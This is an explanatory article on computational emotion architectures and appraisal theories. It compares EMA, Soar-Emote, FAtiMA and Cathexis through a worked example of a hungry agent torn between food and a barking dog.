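# Emotion architectures in which competing affective states vote on behaviour, and how they relate to appraisal theories

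## What emotion theories and emotion models try to explain

An emotion architecture is the part of a computer program or robot that gives it internal states resembling fear, anger or joy and lets those states affect what it does. In one family of designs, each emotion has its own process, or emotion unit, with a numerical intensity that rises and falls with events. Several units can be active at once, and they compete or vote to decide what the agent does next. Appraisal theories, which come from psychology, explain an emotion by how a person or agent evaluates an event against its goals, expectations and ability to cope. Most computer models of emotion descend from appraisal theories, according to *Computational Models of Emotion*, a review chapter by Marsella, Gratch and Petta from about 2010.

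A hungry agent sees food lying beside a barking dog. Hunger is a reason to approach the food, and the dog is a reason to back off, or perhaps to charge and drive it away. The agent cannot do all of these, and a compromise such as walking halfway and stopping gets it no food and leaves it within reach of the dog. An explanation of what it does next has to cover how it evaluates the situation, including whether the dog is on a chain, how long ago the agent last ate, and whether there is food elsewhere. It also has to cover how the agent gets from conflicting evaluations to a single movement. Appraisal theories explain much about evaluation and less about the final choice, while designs with competing emotion units tend to have the opposite strengths.

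### Emotion, mood, drive and feeling

Words such as "emotion", "feeling" and "mood" have no settled meaning. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky (2005), in *§1-1. Falling in Love*, part of a draft of his book *The Emotion Machine*, compares "emotion" to a suitcase into which people pack dissimilar things, and he sees no way to settle whether anguish, for example, is a feeling or a mood. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, argue that a precise definition presupposes a correct theory, so it comes at the end of research, and a rough working definition will do until then. Theirs covers states such as joy, fear and anger, which are normally reactions to something that a person perceives, imagines or thinks of. These states have a characteristic feel and, at least sometimes, show in actions, expressions and bodily changes.

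By that definition, the agent's fear is an emotion because the dog triggered it and the fear is about the dog. Hunger is a drive, a recurring need that grows until the agent satisfies it, whether or not anything happens to trigger it. A mood is more diffuse, and Marsella and colleagues describe how some modellers represent it as a running summary of recent emotions. In such a model, an agent that had already met two dogs that morning would be on edge before it saw a third.

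A feeling is the experienced part of an emotion. Ventura (2009), in *Emotions*, uses the modeller Eva Hudlicka's division of emotion into first-person experience, outward expression, changes in the body and effects on cognition. A program can have counterparts of the last three even if it remains an open question whether it experiences anything. Reisenzein and colleagues therefore say that an artificial agent "has" an emotion if it has an internal state that plays a causal role like the one the emotion plays in humans. Such a state is a functional emotion. They do not claim that existing machines feel anything.

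### Four families of theory

Theorists of basic emotions hold that evolution produced a set of distinct emotions, including fear and anger. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) argues that emotions evolved for their value in dealing with fundamental life-tasks, and that each has its own signal, physiology and typical triggers. In his account, they all start quickly, last briefly and occur involuntarily. He acknowledges that he is going beyond what is empirically known. Traditional theories of this kind also assume that particular emotions have specialised brain circuits. A program with separate modules for fear and anger is close to this view.

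Dimensional theories describe a person's affect at any moment as one point in a continuous space, rather than as a set of separate emotions. The space usually has an axis for valence (how pleasant the state is) and one for arousal (how activated the person is). A common three-axis version adds dominance, the sense of being in control. Many dimensional theorists regard "fear" and "anger" as everyday labels that match no particular brain circuit. In an example from the psychologist James Russell, which Marsella and colleagues retell, a bear walks out of the forest and the person's affect changes sharply. The person then attributes the change to the bear, and only afterwards works out what the bear means for their goals. It is hard to see how affective states could vote in such a theory, since the person is in only one at a time.

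Appraisal theorists hold that an agent first judges its situation, and that this judgement causes the emotion. The same dog may frighten an agent that judges itself unable to cope and anger one that judges the dog to be an obstacle it could drive off. Each dimension of the judgement, such as likelihood or controllability, is called an appraisal variable. Appraisal theorists accept that one situation can trigger several appraisals at once but, as Marsella and colleagues observe, they have said rather little about how these combine into one overall state, which the designer of competing emotion units has to decide.

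The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues developed the theory of constructed emotion, which denies that emotions come ready-made. As *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) summarises it, an emotion emerges when the brain interprets signals from the world and the body using concepts that a person has learned, partly from their culture. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* (2021) lists four ingredients, none of them specific to emotion: core affect (the mental representation of bodily changes), conceptualisation, attention and putting the emotion into words. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects that the theory's emphasis on sensing the body fits poorly with the evidence on the much older James–Lange theory, which derives emotions from bodily changes. The review prefers the neuroscientist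 Edmund Rolls's account, in which rewards and punishers produce emotional states that supply the goals of action.

The families of emotion theory overlap. Ekman includes automatic appraisal among the features that all basic emotions share. Marsella and colleagues find that the pleasure dimension roughly matches the judgement that an event helps one's goals, and that dominance roughly matches the ability to cope. For someone building an agent, the disagreement that matters is over what the competing units would be. Basic emotions would supply a handful of permanent units, whereas dimensional and constructionist accounts contain nothing like a permanent fear unit. An engineer can build one anyway, but the result is a model of human emotion only if people have something like separate fear and anger systems, which psychologists still dispute.

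### Simon's interrupts

Action selection is how an agent chooses among the actions it could take. It becomes a problem as soon as the agent has more than one goal. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon addressed this problem in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), in reply to a criticism by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had pointed out that human thought is closely tied to feeling and almost always serves several motives at once, and that computer programs showed neither trait.

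Simon assumed that the central nervous system is basically a serial processor, able to deal with only a few items at a time. Such a processor can serve many goals without emotion. It can queue them, so that a new need waits until the current task ends, or give each a regular slot, as with sleep. It can also combine several goals into one test. In Simon's example, a gentleman's dinner must satisfy his hunger but must also be cooked, legally obtained and eaten in suitable dress. Queuing works only if the goals together take up a small fraction of the available time and each arises well before it becomes vital. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough to leave time for finding food.

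The dog breaks the second condition. If the agent queues fleeing behind eating, it may never get to flee. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which must check more or less continuously for urgent conditions while the main program runs and be able to set that program aside, whether or not the agent later resumes it. He named three kinds of trigger: a loud or sudden event outside, a bodily need that has crossed its threshold, and an association in memory. The dog's bark, a day without food and the memory of an earlier bite could set off all three at once in our agent.

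For Simon, this mechanism is emotion. An interruption replaces the current goals and often arouses the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and similar functions. The arousal produces the feeling. Simon concentrated on the goals and largely set aside the arousal and the feeling. On his account, emotion should fade with practice, because familiar situations need fewer interruptions. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one runs a single program that covers both talking and balancing. Emotion can also do harm, as when each new bark interrupts the retreat that the previous bark started and the agent never gets away.

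Simon conceded that the theory probably leaves out some emotions, such as being intensely moved by music. It also explains little about competition between emotions, because the conflict it describes is between goals. The model has one interrupt system, and the response that follows an interruption depends on the stimulus and on what the organism has inherited or learned. Fear and anger therefore don't compete to determine the response to the same stimulus. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon's theory and their own in a line of "conflict theories", in which emotions arise as disturbances when goals interrupt or contradict one another.

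### Minsky's proto-specialists

In section *16.3 Mental Proto-Specialists* of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky imagines engineers building an artificial animal with a separate agency, or "proto-specialist", for each of its needs. The one for thirst has its own sensors, effectors and small mind. Taken literally, the plan produces an animal with a dozen sets of heads and feet that get in one another's way. Most real animals avoid this duplication by having the specialists share one body, which creates the problem of action selection, because one set of legs can go in only one direction at a time. Minsky extends the scheme to emotions in section *16.1 Emotion*, where he treats them as varieties of thought, each based on a different specialised machine in the brain.

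If the most urgent need always takes control, an agent can keep switching between needs without satisfying either. *16.4 Cross-Exclusion* gives the example of an animal that is slightly more hungry than thirsty. It walks to a distant plain, takes one bite and finds that thirst is now more urgent, so it walks to a lake, where one sip makes hunger more urgent again. It spends its life walking while both needs grow. The agent beside the dog could get stuck in the same way over a few metres, if each step towards the food raises its fear and each step back leaves hunger stronger than fear again. Comparing the urgencies less often would help, but would make the animal slow to react in an emergency. Minsky's other remedy is cross-exclusion, in which each agency inhibits its rivals. A small lead then grows quickly into full control, which the winner keeps until a strong outside influence dislodges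 it.

Minsky thought that infants might work this way because they switch so abruptly from smiles to shrieks. *16.9 Infant Emotions* gives two possible explanations. One agency may take over and suppress the rest, or all of them may keep running while only one at a time is expressed, which would give parents a clear signal and keep the other agencies ready for emergencies. The two mechanisms look much alike from the outside, and anyone who infers a robot's inner state from its behaviour has the same difficulty telling them apart.

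By the 2005 draft, Minsky treated competition as only a first stage. Separate instincts competing for control might explain why a small child throws himself backwards in a tantrum at each frustration, but not why, a few weeks later, he feels the rage coming and runs to collapse on something soft. Minsky now proposed "selectors" that turn whole sets of mental resources up or down, so that a threat can arouse parts of anger and parts of fear together. He added that adults can deliberate about whether to attack or retreat. If this is right, pure competition between emotion units describes infants and simple animals better than it describes adults.

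Theorists also disagree about how many processes must run at once. Simon needed only the noticing process to run alongside the main program, while Minsky saw an advantage in keeping every specialist running. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes researchers on reactive agents who went further and required every behaviour module to stay active, arguing that an agent ignores whatever its inactive modules would have sensed. Some of them rejected hierarchical control as a bottleneck, and others kept a hierarchy but still ran the modules in parallel.

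### Agents inside an agent, and the meaning of "vote"

Minsky's "society" of "agents" can be confused with what computer scientists call a multi-agent system, in which several complete agents, such as warehouse robots, act in a shared environment. A proto-specialist is only part of an agent. It has no body of its own, so a deadlock between fear and hunger harms the one agent that contains them. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) starts from this inner sense and describes the brain's functions as the product of thousands of specialised sub-systems. Competing emotions are also parts of a single agent. A society of agents that each have a full set of emotions raises different questions, such as how they negotiate and trust one another.

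People use "vote" just as loosely. Its meanings range from winner-take-all, in which the most active unit alone decides (cross-exclusion is one way to get this), to something like a ballot, in which every unit's preferences over the possible actions count. Only the ballot is voting in the strict sense, and the two can lead to different behaviour. Suppose hunger ranks a direct approach to the food first and fear ranks flight first, while both rank a wide circle to the far side of the food second. With the same hunger and fear, a ballot can select the circle, but winner-take-all never will.

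### What the models are for

People model emotion to explain humans, control machines or make characters convincing, and each goal has a different measure of success. Psychologists judge a model by how closely it matches human emotion. Writing the program can be useful even before the model is tested, because it exposes what a theory leaves vague. For example, appraisal theorists often give blame a key role but seldom specify how a person decides that someone is to blame, which a programmer has to do. Psychologists have so far made little use of computational work. Reisenzein and colleagues cite a finding that the *Handbook of Emotions*, a standard reference work, contained virtually no citations to the computing literature.

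An engineer wants the machine to act better. Minsky argues in *16.1 Emotion* that any goal, however neutral, will conflict with others if it lasts long enough, so the real question is "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". Ventura adds evidence from the neuroscientist Antonio Damásio, who studied patients with damage to the connections between the amygdala, which is central to emotional responses, and the prefrontal cortex. Their IQ scores were normal, yet one of them endlessly weighed the pros and cons of possible appointment dates and could not pick one. In a gambling experiment, Damásio's group offered players four decks of cards. Two decks usually paid $100 but occasionally cost as much as $1,250. The other two usually paid $50, with losses of no more than $100, and were better in the long run. Healthy players moved towards the safer decks, and the patients towards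 the costly ones. The results suggest that emotional signals help people to choose when outcomes are uncertain. They don't show that a machine needs such signals, since a programmer could have it keep a running average of each deck's payoffs.

Characters in games, films and teaching software are meant to affect the person watching, so they may not need inner emotions. Marsella and colleagues cite Cosmo, a tutoring program whose on-screen character applauds when congratulating the student serves its teaching goals. An animator could likewise script the hungry agent to tremble, glance at the dog and creep towards the food, and viewers would see fear competing with hunger even though the character has neither.

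## How appraisal models turn an event into an emotion

A program that follows appraisal theory needs two mappings. The first turns a situation into appraisal variables, such as how likely a harm is and whether the agent can prevent it. The second turns those variables into an emotion. Psychologists have worked mostly on the second, but a programmer has to supply both and then decide how the emotion affects behaviour. Programmers have drawn mainly on the theories of Richard Lazarus, Ira Roseman and Klaus Scherer, and on the OCC theory, named after the initials of Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins.

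### Four theories

Lazarus divided appraisal into two parts. Primary appraisal covers whether an event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or harms those goals, and which personal concerns it touches, such as self-esteem. Secondary appraisal covers who deserves blame or credit, whether the person can cope, and whether things are likely to get better. Secondary appraisal need not come after primary appraisal.

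Coping is what the person then does about the situation. Problem-focused coping changes the situation, for example by driving the dog away from the food. Emotion-focused coping changes how the person sees it, for example by deciding that the food was not worth having. Both give the person something different to appraise, so the process starts again. Craig Smith and Lazarus described this cycle in 1990, and *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) presents a program that runs it.

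Roseman's theory assigns one discrete emotion to each combination of a few appraisals. An event that conflicts with a person's motives produces fear if it is still uncertain, arises from circumstances and is hard to control. It produces anger if another person caused it and something can be done about it. Roseman also separates seeking a reward from avoiding a punishment, so getting something good brings joy and escaping something bad brings relief. A programmer can easily turn this scheme into a lookup table.

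Ortony, Clore and Collins classify emotions by what they are reactions to. People judge events against their own goals, the actions of agents against their standards, and objects against their tastes. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event. Anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever brought it about. They define 22 emotions this way, and Marsella and colleagues note that many programs adopt the definitions directly. The theory does not explain how an emotion develops from one second to the next.

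In Scherer's component process model, a person checks an event in a fixed order: first its relevance, then its implications, then their own ability to cope, and finally how it fits their norms and self-image. Scherer's main argument for this order is that working out the consequences of something irrelevant would waste effort. He defines an emotion as a period in which five systems change together. *Enjoying Sad Music* lists them as appraisal, bodily regulation, action tendencies, expression and feeling. Each check affects the other systems as soon as it has a result, which *The CODA Model* calls "immediate efference". A person who hears a dog bark can therefore tense up before working out whether the dog can reach them. Naming the emotion is an optional later step.

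The four sets of appraisal variables overlap a good deal:

| What the agent evaluates | Lazarus | Roseman | Ortony, Clore and Collins | Scherer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | no separate variable | unexpectedness | unexpectedness, which affects intensity | suddenness, familiarity, predictability |
| Bearing on goals | goal relevance, goal congruence | consistency with motives; reward or punishment | desirability of the event | goal relevance, conduciveness, urgency |
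| Pleasantness in itself | no separate variable | whether the problem is intrinsic | appeal of the object | intrinsic pleasantness |
| Likelihood | future expectancy | probability | likelihood; whether a hope or fear comes true | outcome probability, discrepancy from expectation |
| Cause | blame or credit | self, another person or circumstances | the agent responsible for the action | agent and motive |
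| Ability to cope | coping potential | control potential | no defining variable | control, power, adjustment |
| Norms | part of personal concerns | no separate variable | praiseworthiness of the action | internal and external standards |

The gap in the OCC column affects how the theory explains anger at the dog. In the other three theories, an agent's ability to deal with the dog helps determine whether the agent is afraid or angry. In OCC, anger depends on whether the agent disapproves of what the dog is doing, so holding a large stick gives the agent no more reason to be angry. Marsella and Gratch began with OCC's definitions and later added controllability to their rule for anger, after comparing their program with human responses.

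In *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds*, Scherer and Meuleman (2013) used an online survey of 5,969 people to test how well such patterns match the emotions people report. Each person recalled an emotional event, chose one or two of 13 labels for it and answered questions about how they had appraised it. A program compared the answers with Scherer's predicted profile for each emotion. The program's top prediction matched one of the person's labels in 51% of cases, against roughly 15% for random guessing.

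The program did much worse on anger. Of the 1,273 people whose label belonged to the anger family, it placed 740 in the distress family, which includes fear and sadness, and only 474 in the anger family. So the theory is poor at separating anger from distress, the distinction that matters most in the dog example. The survey also can't show that appraisals cause emotions, because people who have already called an episode "anger" may remember their appraisals in a way that fits the word.

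### EMA: a frame for every fact that matters

EMA, short for Emotion and Adaptation, represents the situation in what Marsella and Gratch call the causal interpretation. This is the agent's working memory, and it covers past events, the present state of the world, and possible future actions and their outcomes. Each fact, such as "the dog is approaching", is a proposition. It can have a utility, which measures how much the agent wants or dreads it, and a probability if it is about the future. Actions have preconditions and effects, and links between them show where one action enables or blocks another. For example, the dog must be able to reach the agent to attack, and a short chain would block that precondition.

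In EMA, perception, planning and memory write their results into the causal interpretation, and appraisal only reads it. EMA maintains an appraisal frame for each proposition, which is a set of values for the appraisal variables. These variables include desirability, likelihood, expectedness, who is responsible, controllability (whether the agent could change the outcome) and changeability (whether something else could change it). The program updates all frames in parallel, so an action with one good and one bad consequence produces two frames at once.

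Simple rules then attach emotion labels. An uncertain outcome yields hope if it is desirable and fear if it is undesirable. Once the outcome is certain, hope gives way to joy and fear to sadness. If someone else is responsible for an undesirable outcome and the agent has some control over it, the label is anger. Anything unexpected yields surprise. A frame can have more than one label, but this has little effect on what the agent does, because EMA bases the agent's response on the appraisal variables.

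Only one frame at a time determines the agent's expression and its next response. Whenever the agent performs a mental operation, such as revising a belief or extending a plan, the frames connected with that operation become active. EMA then adjusts their intensities for mood, which it computes by adding up the intensities of all frames that share a label and compressing each sum into the range from 0 to 1. For example, it adds the hope part of the mood to the intensity of an active hope frame and the fear part to that of an active fear frame. EMA then selects the active frame with the highest total.

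Coping works backwards from the winning frame to whatever produced it. An agent with enough control gathers information, makes a plan or acts. If it has little control but the situation may change by itself, it puts off acting. It avoids a threat it cannot control, for example by running away. It can also change its own mind. Wishful thinking lowers the probability of a feared outcome, distancing lowers the value of a threatened goal, and resignation drops an intention. EMA proposes all the strategies that apply but adopts them one at a time. Each strategy changes the causal interpretation or the world, which in turn changes the frames. This is how reappraisal happens in EMA.

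Marsella and Gratch illustrate the cycle with an accident in their laboratory, when a pigeon flew in through the window while they were filming actors. In 2.6 seconds one actor appeared to go from surprise to fear, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, relaxed, and moved forward to help it. In the EMA simulation, the bird is at first too close to hit. The agent therefore has little control, so the threat causes fear and the agent runs. Running creates enough distance to swing the umbrella, so control rises and fear gives way to anger, even though the possible injury is as undesirable as before.

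Other theories can explain the same film clip. In Scherer's theory, the relevance check would produce the surprise, the implication check the fear, the coping check the raised umbrella and the norms check the concern for the bird. Smith and Leslie Kirby proposed a fast appraisal based on memory and a slower one based on reasoning, which could account for the early and late reactions. Marsella and Gratch prefer a single fast kind of appraisal and attribute the delays to perception, inference and action. They concede that a model with several interacting processes is hard to falsify, and that EMA's timings are free parameters set by the modeller. The simulation is also clearly wrong when the bird gets caught in another actor's hair, because it produces anger, whereas the actor in the film seems concerned for the bird.

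### The dog and the food, worked through

In EMA, the intensity of a threat is its likelihood multiplied by the utility of the goal at risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that getting the food has a utility of 0.6 for the hungry agent and being bitten has a utility of −1.0. The agent thinks that if it goes ahead, it has a 0.7 chance of getting the food and a 0.4 chance of being bitten. Its hope then has an intensity of 0.42 and its fear of the dog 0.40, so hope is slightly stronger before mood is taken into account.

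Now suppose that a storm is also coming, with a 0.5 chance of destroying the agent's shelter, a loss as bad as a bite. Marsella and Gratch specify only that an S-shaped function turns the summed intensities into mood. With the standard logistic curve, the result is as follows:

| Frame | Intensity | Mood for that emotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of eating | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Fear of the dog | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
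| Fear for the shelter | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |

The agent has just looked at the dog and the food, so only those two frames are active. Fear of the dog wins, although hope would have won narrowly without the storm. Fear for the shelter has the highest total but doesn't compete, because the agent isn't thinking about the storm.

The agent's response then depends on its control over the threat. If it knows no way to stop an attack, it backs off. If it then sees a stick from a few metres away, it can now drive the dog off, so its control rises, and it becomes angry and starts to plan. If it instead notices that the dog is on a short chain, the likelihood of a bite drops to zero and hope becomes dominant without any further decision.

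Wishful thinking could have the same effect as the chain. If the agent convinces itself that the chance of being bitten is only 0.2, its total fear of the dog falls to about 0.87 and hope wins. The agent then walks towards the dog, although the danger hasn't changed. Marsella and Gratch include such strategies because people use them, which is a good reason when modelling human coping but not when designing a robot that has to get its food safely.

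### Soar-Emote: appraisals from the control cycle

EMA computes appraisals to produce emotions and coping. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) argue that an agent needs most of the same information just to act. Their model, often known as Soar-Emote, uses Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents, and follows a control cycle by the AI researcher Allen Newell. In simplified form, the agent perceives its surroundings, encodes each stimulus, attends to one, comprehends it, forms an intention and acts. A further stage, tasking, sets or drops goals.

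Each stage supplies some of Scherer's appraisal variables. Perceiving and encoding a stimulus reveal whether it is sudden, unpredictable, pleasant or relevant to the goal. The agent needs these values to decide where to attend. Comprehension adds who or what is responsible, how much power the agent has, and whether the stimulus matches what the agent predicted. Forming an intention produces a new prediction and an estimate of how likely it is to come true. The appraisals occur in a partial order, as in Scherer's theory, but here this is partly because later stages cannot start without data from earlier ones.

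The dog, the food and the bark would each start a separate frame. The agent picks one at random, with more extreme appraisals more likely to be chosen. If it picks the food, the dog's frame stays unfinished and has no influence on the agent's current emotion. For one cycle, the agent could be simply pleased even though the dog is a metre away. EMA would have appraised the possible bite as soon as it entered the causal interpretation.

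The emotion in Soar-Emote is the whole active frame, and it does not need a name. Mood is a second frame that starts at neutral. In every cycle, it moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion and then fades by 1%. If the dog scores −1 for its effect on the agent's goal, mood on that dimension falls to about −0.10 after one cycle and −0.19 after two. The program combines emotion and mood into a third frame, the feeling. Values with the same sign strengthen each other, and equal and opposite values cancel out.

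The model combines emotion and mood into a feeling one appraisal variable at a time, with odd results. According to Marinier and colleagues, an emotion close to joy and a mood close to anxiety can produce a feeling whose nearest label is disgust. They consider this an interesting prediction but have not yet investigated it. In a design with emotion units, by contrast, joy and anxiety would remain separate and could favour different actions.

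Their intensity formula has two parts. One averages the numerical appraisals other than the two that concern expectation. The other is a surprise factor, where OP is the estimated probability of the predicted outcome and DE is how far the actual outcome departs from the prediction:

surprise factor = (1 − OP)(1 − DE) + OP × DE

The model multiplies the average by this factor. If the agent was certain of a meal and gets it, OP is 1, DE is 0 and the intensity is zero. If it was certain of the meal but the dog eats the food first, both values are 1 and the disappointment has full strength. The factor captures how surprises move people more than routine events do, but it overstates the effect, because an agent that was certain of being bitten would feel nothing when bitten. In EMA, by contrast, certainty makes the reaction stronger.

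In the model, feeling mainly determines when the agent gives up. Marinier and colleagues put the agent in a maze game resembling Pac-Man. If the direct route was blocked, the agent set itself a subtask, such as getting around a wall. The more intensely negative its feeling became during a subtask, the more likely it was to abandon the goal. They ran 1,000 trials in each of five mazes. In the one unsolvable maze, negative feelings outweighed positive ones, and the agent gave up sooner than in its failed attempts at the most winding solvable maze. The trials show that feelings can carry useful information about progress, although Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that a program could decide when to give up without them.

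### FAtiMA: goals, standards and personality

FAtiMA stands for FearNot! Affective Mind Architecture. João Dias and Ana Paiva described the original design in *Feeling and Reasoning* (2005). FAtiMA drove the characters in FearNot!, a program in which schoolchildren watch a bullying story and advise the victim. Marsella and colleagues describe FearNot! as based on EMA. Like EMA, it has a planner and coping strategies, but its emotions come from the OCC model.

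The design has two layers. In the reactive layer, an author writes rules that assign OCC variables to events, such as a rule that a growling dog is undesirable for this character. The rules give each emotion a potential. A character's personality includes a threshold for every emotion, and the emotion's intensity is the amount by which its potential exceeds that threshold. If the growl creates a fear potential of 6, a timid character with a threshold of 2 feels fear at intensity 4, and a bold one with a threshold of 7 feels none. The intensity then decays at a rate also set by the personality. Strong emotions can trigger action tendencies directly, so that a distressed character cries without planning to.

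The deliberative layer deals with goals. A plan that seems likely to achieve something important generates hope, and a likely failure generates fear. When several goals are active, the character concentrates on the one that produces the strongest emotion. The hungry agent would have hopes and fears about both getting the food and staying unhurt, and the strongest of these would decide which goal it plans for next.

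### Where appraisals compete

All three programs therefore contain competition, although none has a permanent fear unit or anger unit. In FAtiMA the competitors are goals. In Soar-Emote they are stimuli, which compete for attention before the agent has fully appraised them. In EMA they are appraisal frames, and the result is close to winner-take-all. The number of frames that share an emotion affects the result only through mood. Ten small fears can help an eleventh win by raising the fear part of the mood, but they don't each vote on how the agent responds.

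Interpretations can also compete, within limits. A bark might mean that the dog is about to attack or that it is guarding something, and each reading would lead to a different appraisal. EMA can assign a probability to an attack because it lies in the future, but it treats the agent's knowledge of the present as certain. An agent therefore cannot represent being only 60% sure that the dog's chain is fastened. EMA's agents change their interpretation when they perceive or infer something new, or when coping leads them to adopt a more comfortable belief.

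People often report more than one emotion at once. In Scherer and Meuleman's survey, only 27.6% of respondents chose just one label, and every pair of labels appeared except fear with contempt. Some respondents were probably describing a sequence, such as anger followed by sadness, or trying to find the right word. Other pairs look like real mixtures, such as the joy and fear that people recalled from the birth of a first child. EMA can represent such a mixture as two frames about the same birth, but it acts on only one frame at a time.

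### What the programmer has to add

The theories assume that the agent already understands its situation well enough to appraise it. In EMA's pigeon simulation, the crucial step is inferring that the bird may attack. EMA had no general ability to recognise intentions, so Marsella and Gratch wrote a rule for this one case. They also had to specify that running away counts as avoiding an attack. With both supplied, the appraisal is simple pattern matching. Some systems avoid the problem. In ALMA, a tool for building emotional characters, the developer states how a character should appraise each kind of event.

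The four theories also don't specify how to calculate an emotion's intensity from utility and probability. EMA multiplies the two, while FLAME, a model for characters in interactive stories, adds them. For the agent beside the dog, addition gives a hope of 1.3 (0.7 + 0.6) and a fear of 1.4 (0.4 + 1.0). Before mood is included, a FLAME-style formula would therefore make the agent retreat, whereas EMA's would send it towards the food. Marsella and colleagues report that multiplication fitted human reactions better, especially for hope and fear, in a study of people playing the board game Battleship.

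A program also has to keep track of what each emotion is about. EMA does this automatically because every appraisal frame belongs to a proposition. WASABI loses this information when it converts appraisals into a position in a space of pleasure, arousal and dominance. An agent built this way could be in a fearful state with no record that a dog caused it, and would have to work out what to run from.

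Finally, the models differ in how long an emotion lasts. In EMA, fear of the dog ends as soon as the agent believes that an attack is impossible, and only the rest of its mood carries over. In Soar-Emote, the emotion changes when attention moves elsewhere, but the mood it leaves behind fades slowly. A FAtiMA agent stays afraid for a while after the dog has gone, because the intensity of its fear takes time to decay.

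## How emotion units build up and suppress one another

Cathexis has permanent emotion units and an explicit rule for how each one raises or lowers the others, unlike EMA, Soar-Emote and FAtiMA. *Cathexis* (Velásquez, 1996), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built on the proto-specialists of Minsky, who was one of Velásquez's two supervisors. *Modeling Emotions and Other Motivations in Synthetic Agents* (Velásquez, 1997) presented the model to other AI researchers as a tool for building game characters, tutoring software and computer interfaces.

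Cathexis has six emotion units: anger, fear, distress or sadness, enjoyment or happiness, disgust, and surprise. Each covers a family of related states, so irritation and rage are both anger at different intensities. Grief and jealousy have no units of their own, and Velásquez treats grief as sadness mixed with anger and fear, and jealousy as anger with some fear and sadness. He also gives the example of Uta Pippig, who said after winning the Boston Marathon that she was happy to have won, surprised, a little sad that the race was over, and somewhat fearful because she had had abdominal pain while running. Cathexis would represent her state as four active units.

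The AI researcher Rolf Pfeifer suspected that emotions emerge from the workings of a whole system and are not separate things. Velásquez accepts this for many affective states but not for his six basic emotions. His program can't settle the disagreement, because he built the six units into it.

### What raises an emotion's intensity

Earlier programs often generated emotions with if-then rules. In Pfeifer's program FEELER, for example, the agent becomes angry at a person if its situation is bad and that person caused it intentionally. Such a rule labels an emotion but doesn't determine how strong it is or when it ends. In Cathexis, each unit has sensors that continuously monitor the world and the agent's internal state, and these sensors push the unit's intensity up or down. Velásquez calls the sources of these changes elicitors and takes their four types from the psychologist Carroll Izard:

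| Elicitor | What it covers | Possible effect on the agent beside the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | hormones, drugs, sleep, diet, temperature | a sleepless night makes anger more likely |
| Sensorimotor | facial expression, posture, muscle tension | clenching a fist strengthens anger |
| Motivational | drives, pain, other emotions | hunger adds to distress |
| Cognitive | appraisals, beliefs, memories | judging that the dog may bite adds to fear |

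Only the cognitive elicitors involve appraisal in the usual sense. The neural elicitors can run all the time, so an agent may become angry without evaluating anything. The 1996 program did not yet include memory, so being bitten by one dog could not make the agent afraid of a similar dog later.

Velásquez adapted Roseman's theory for the cognitive elicitors. He chose it because it covers a wide range of situations, makes testable predictions and allows for motives that don't come from thinking. He added unexpectedness as an appraisal, since Roseman's own results suggested that novelty, rather than uncertainty, causes surprise. He also dropped the emotions for which Cathexis has no unit, including hope, which he regarded as an emotion combined with a thought. In EMA, the prospect of a meal gives the hungry agent hope, but in Cathexis it can only add to enjoyment.

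The program multiplies each appraisal's numerical value by a weight. If it then adds the products together, a high value for one appraisal can make up for a low value for another. A very harmful event could therefore cause some fear even if the agent had it fully under control, whereas in Roseman's theory fear requires a threat that is both uncertain and hard to control.

### The intensity equation

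At every update, Cathexis calculates each unit's new intensity from four quantities:

new intensity = decayed old intensity + elicitors + excitation − inhibition

It then raises any negative result to zero and cuts any result above the unit's ceiling down to the ceiling. In symbols, for emotion i at time t:

Iᵢ(t) = clip[ Dᵢ(Iᵢ(t − 1)) + Σₖ Lₖᵢ + Σₗ Xₗᵢ Iₗ(t) − Σₘ Nₘᵢ Iₘ(t) ]

Here Iᵢ is the intensity of emotion i, and Dᵢ is its decay function. Lₖᵢ is the contribution of elicitor k. Xₗᵢ is the excitatory gain, which determines how strongly emotion l raises emotion i, and Nₘᵢ is the inhibitory gain, which determines how strongly emotion m lowers it. "Clip" keeps the result between zero and the ceiling.

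Decay makes an emotion fade when nothing sustains it. Velásquez lets the developer choose a decay function for each emotion. Anger could fade at a fixed rate, for example, while fear fades only when the threat has gone.

Each unit also has an activation threshold. A unit affects other units and behaviour only when its intensity exceeds the threshold, and then its full intensity counts. With a threshold of 0.15, an intensity of 0.14 has no effect, but 0.16 counts as 0.16, so a very small change can switch a unit's influence on or off. FAtiMA would instead subtract the threshold and count 0.16 as 0.01.

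### One update beside the dog

The numbers in this example are invented. The hungry agent has been looking forward to the food, so its enjoyment is 0.5. Its fear is still at 0.2 from an earlier bark, and its anger is zero. The dog now steps between the agent and the food. This and the continued sight of the food add 0.7 to fear, 0.45 to enjoyment and 0.3 to anger.

Decay halves each unit's previous intensity, the activation threshold is 0.15, and the ceiling is 1. The designer also makes enjoyment inhibit fear with a gain of 0.2, fear inhibit enjoyment with a gain of 0.5, and fear excite anger with a gain of 0.5. Velásquez's equation uses the other units' current intensities, so fear and enjoyment each depend on the other. The example avoids this circularity by using the other units' previous intensities.

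| Unit | After decay | Elicitors | Effect of other units | New intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.10 | + 0.70 | − 0.2 × 0.5 = − 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enjoyment | 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 | + 0.45 | − 0.5 × 0.2 = − 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 0 | + 0.30 | + 0.5 × 0.2 = + 0.10 | 0.40 |

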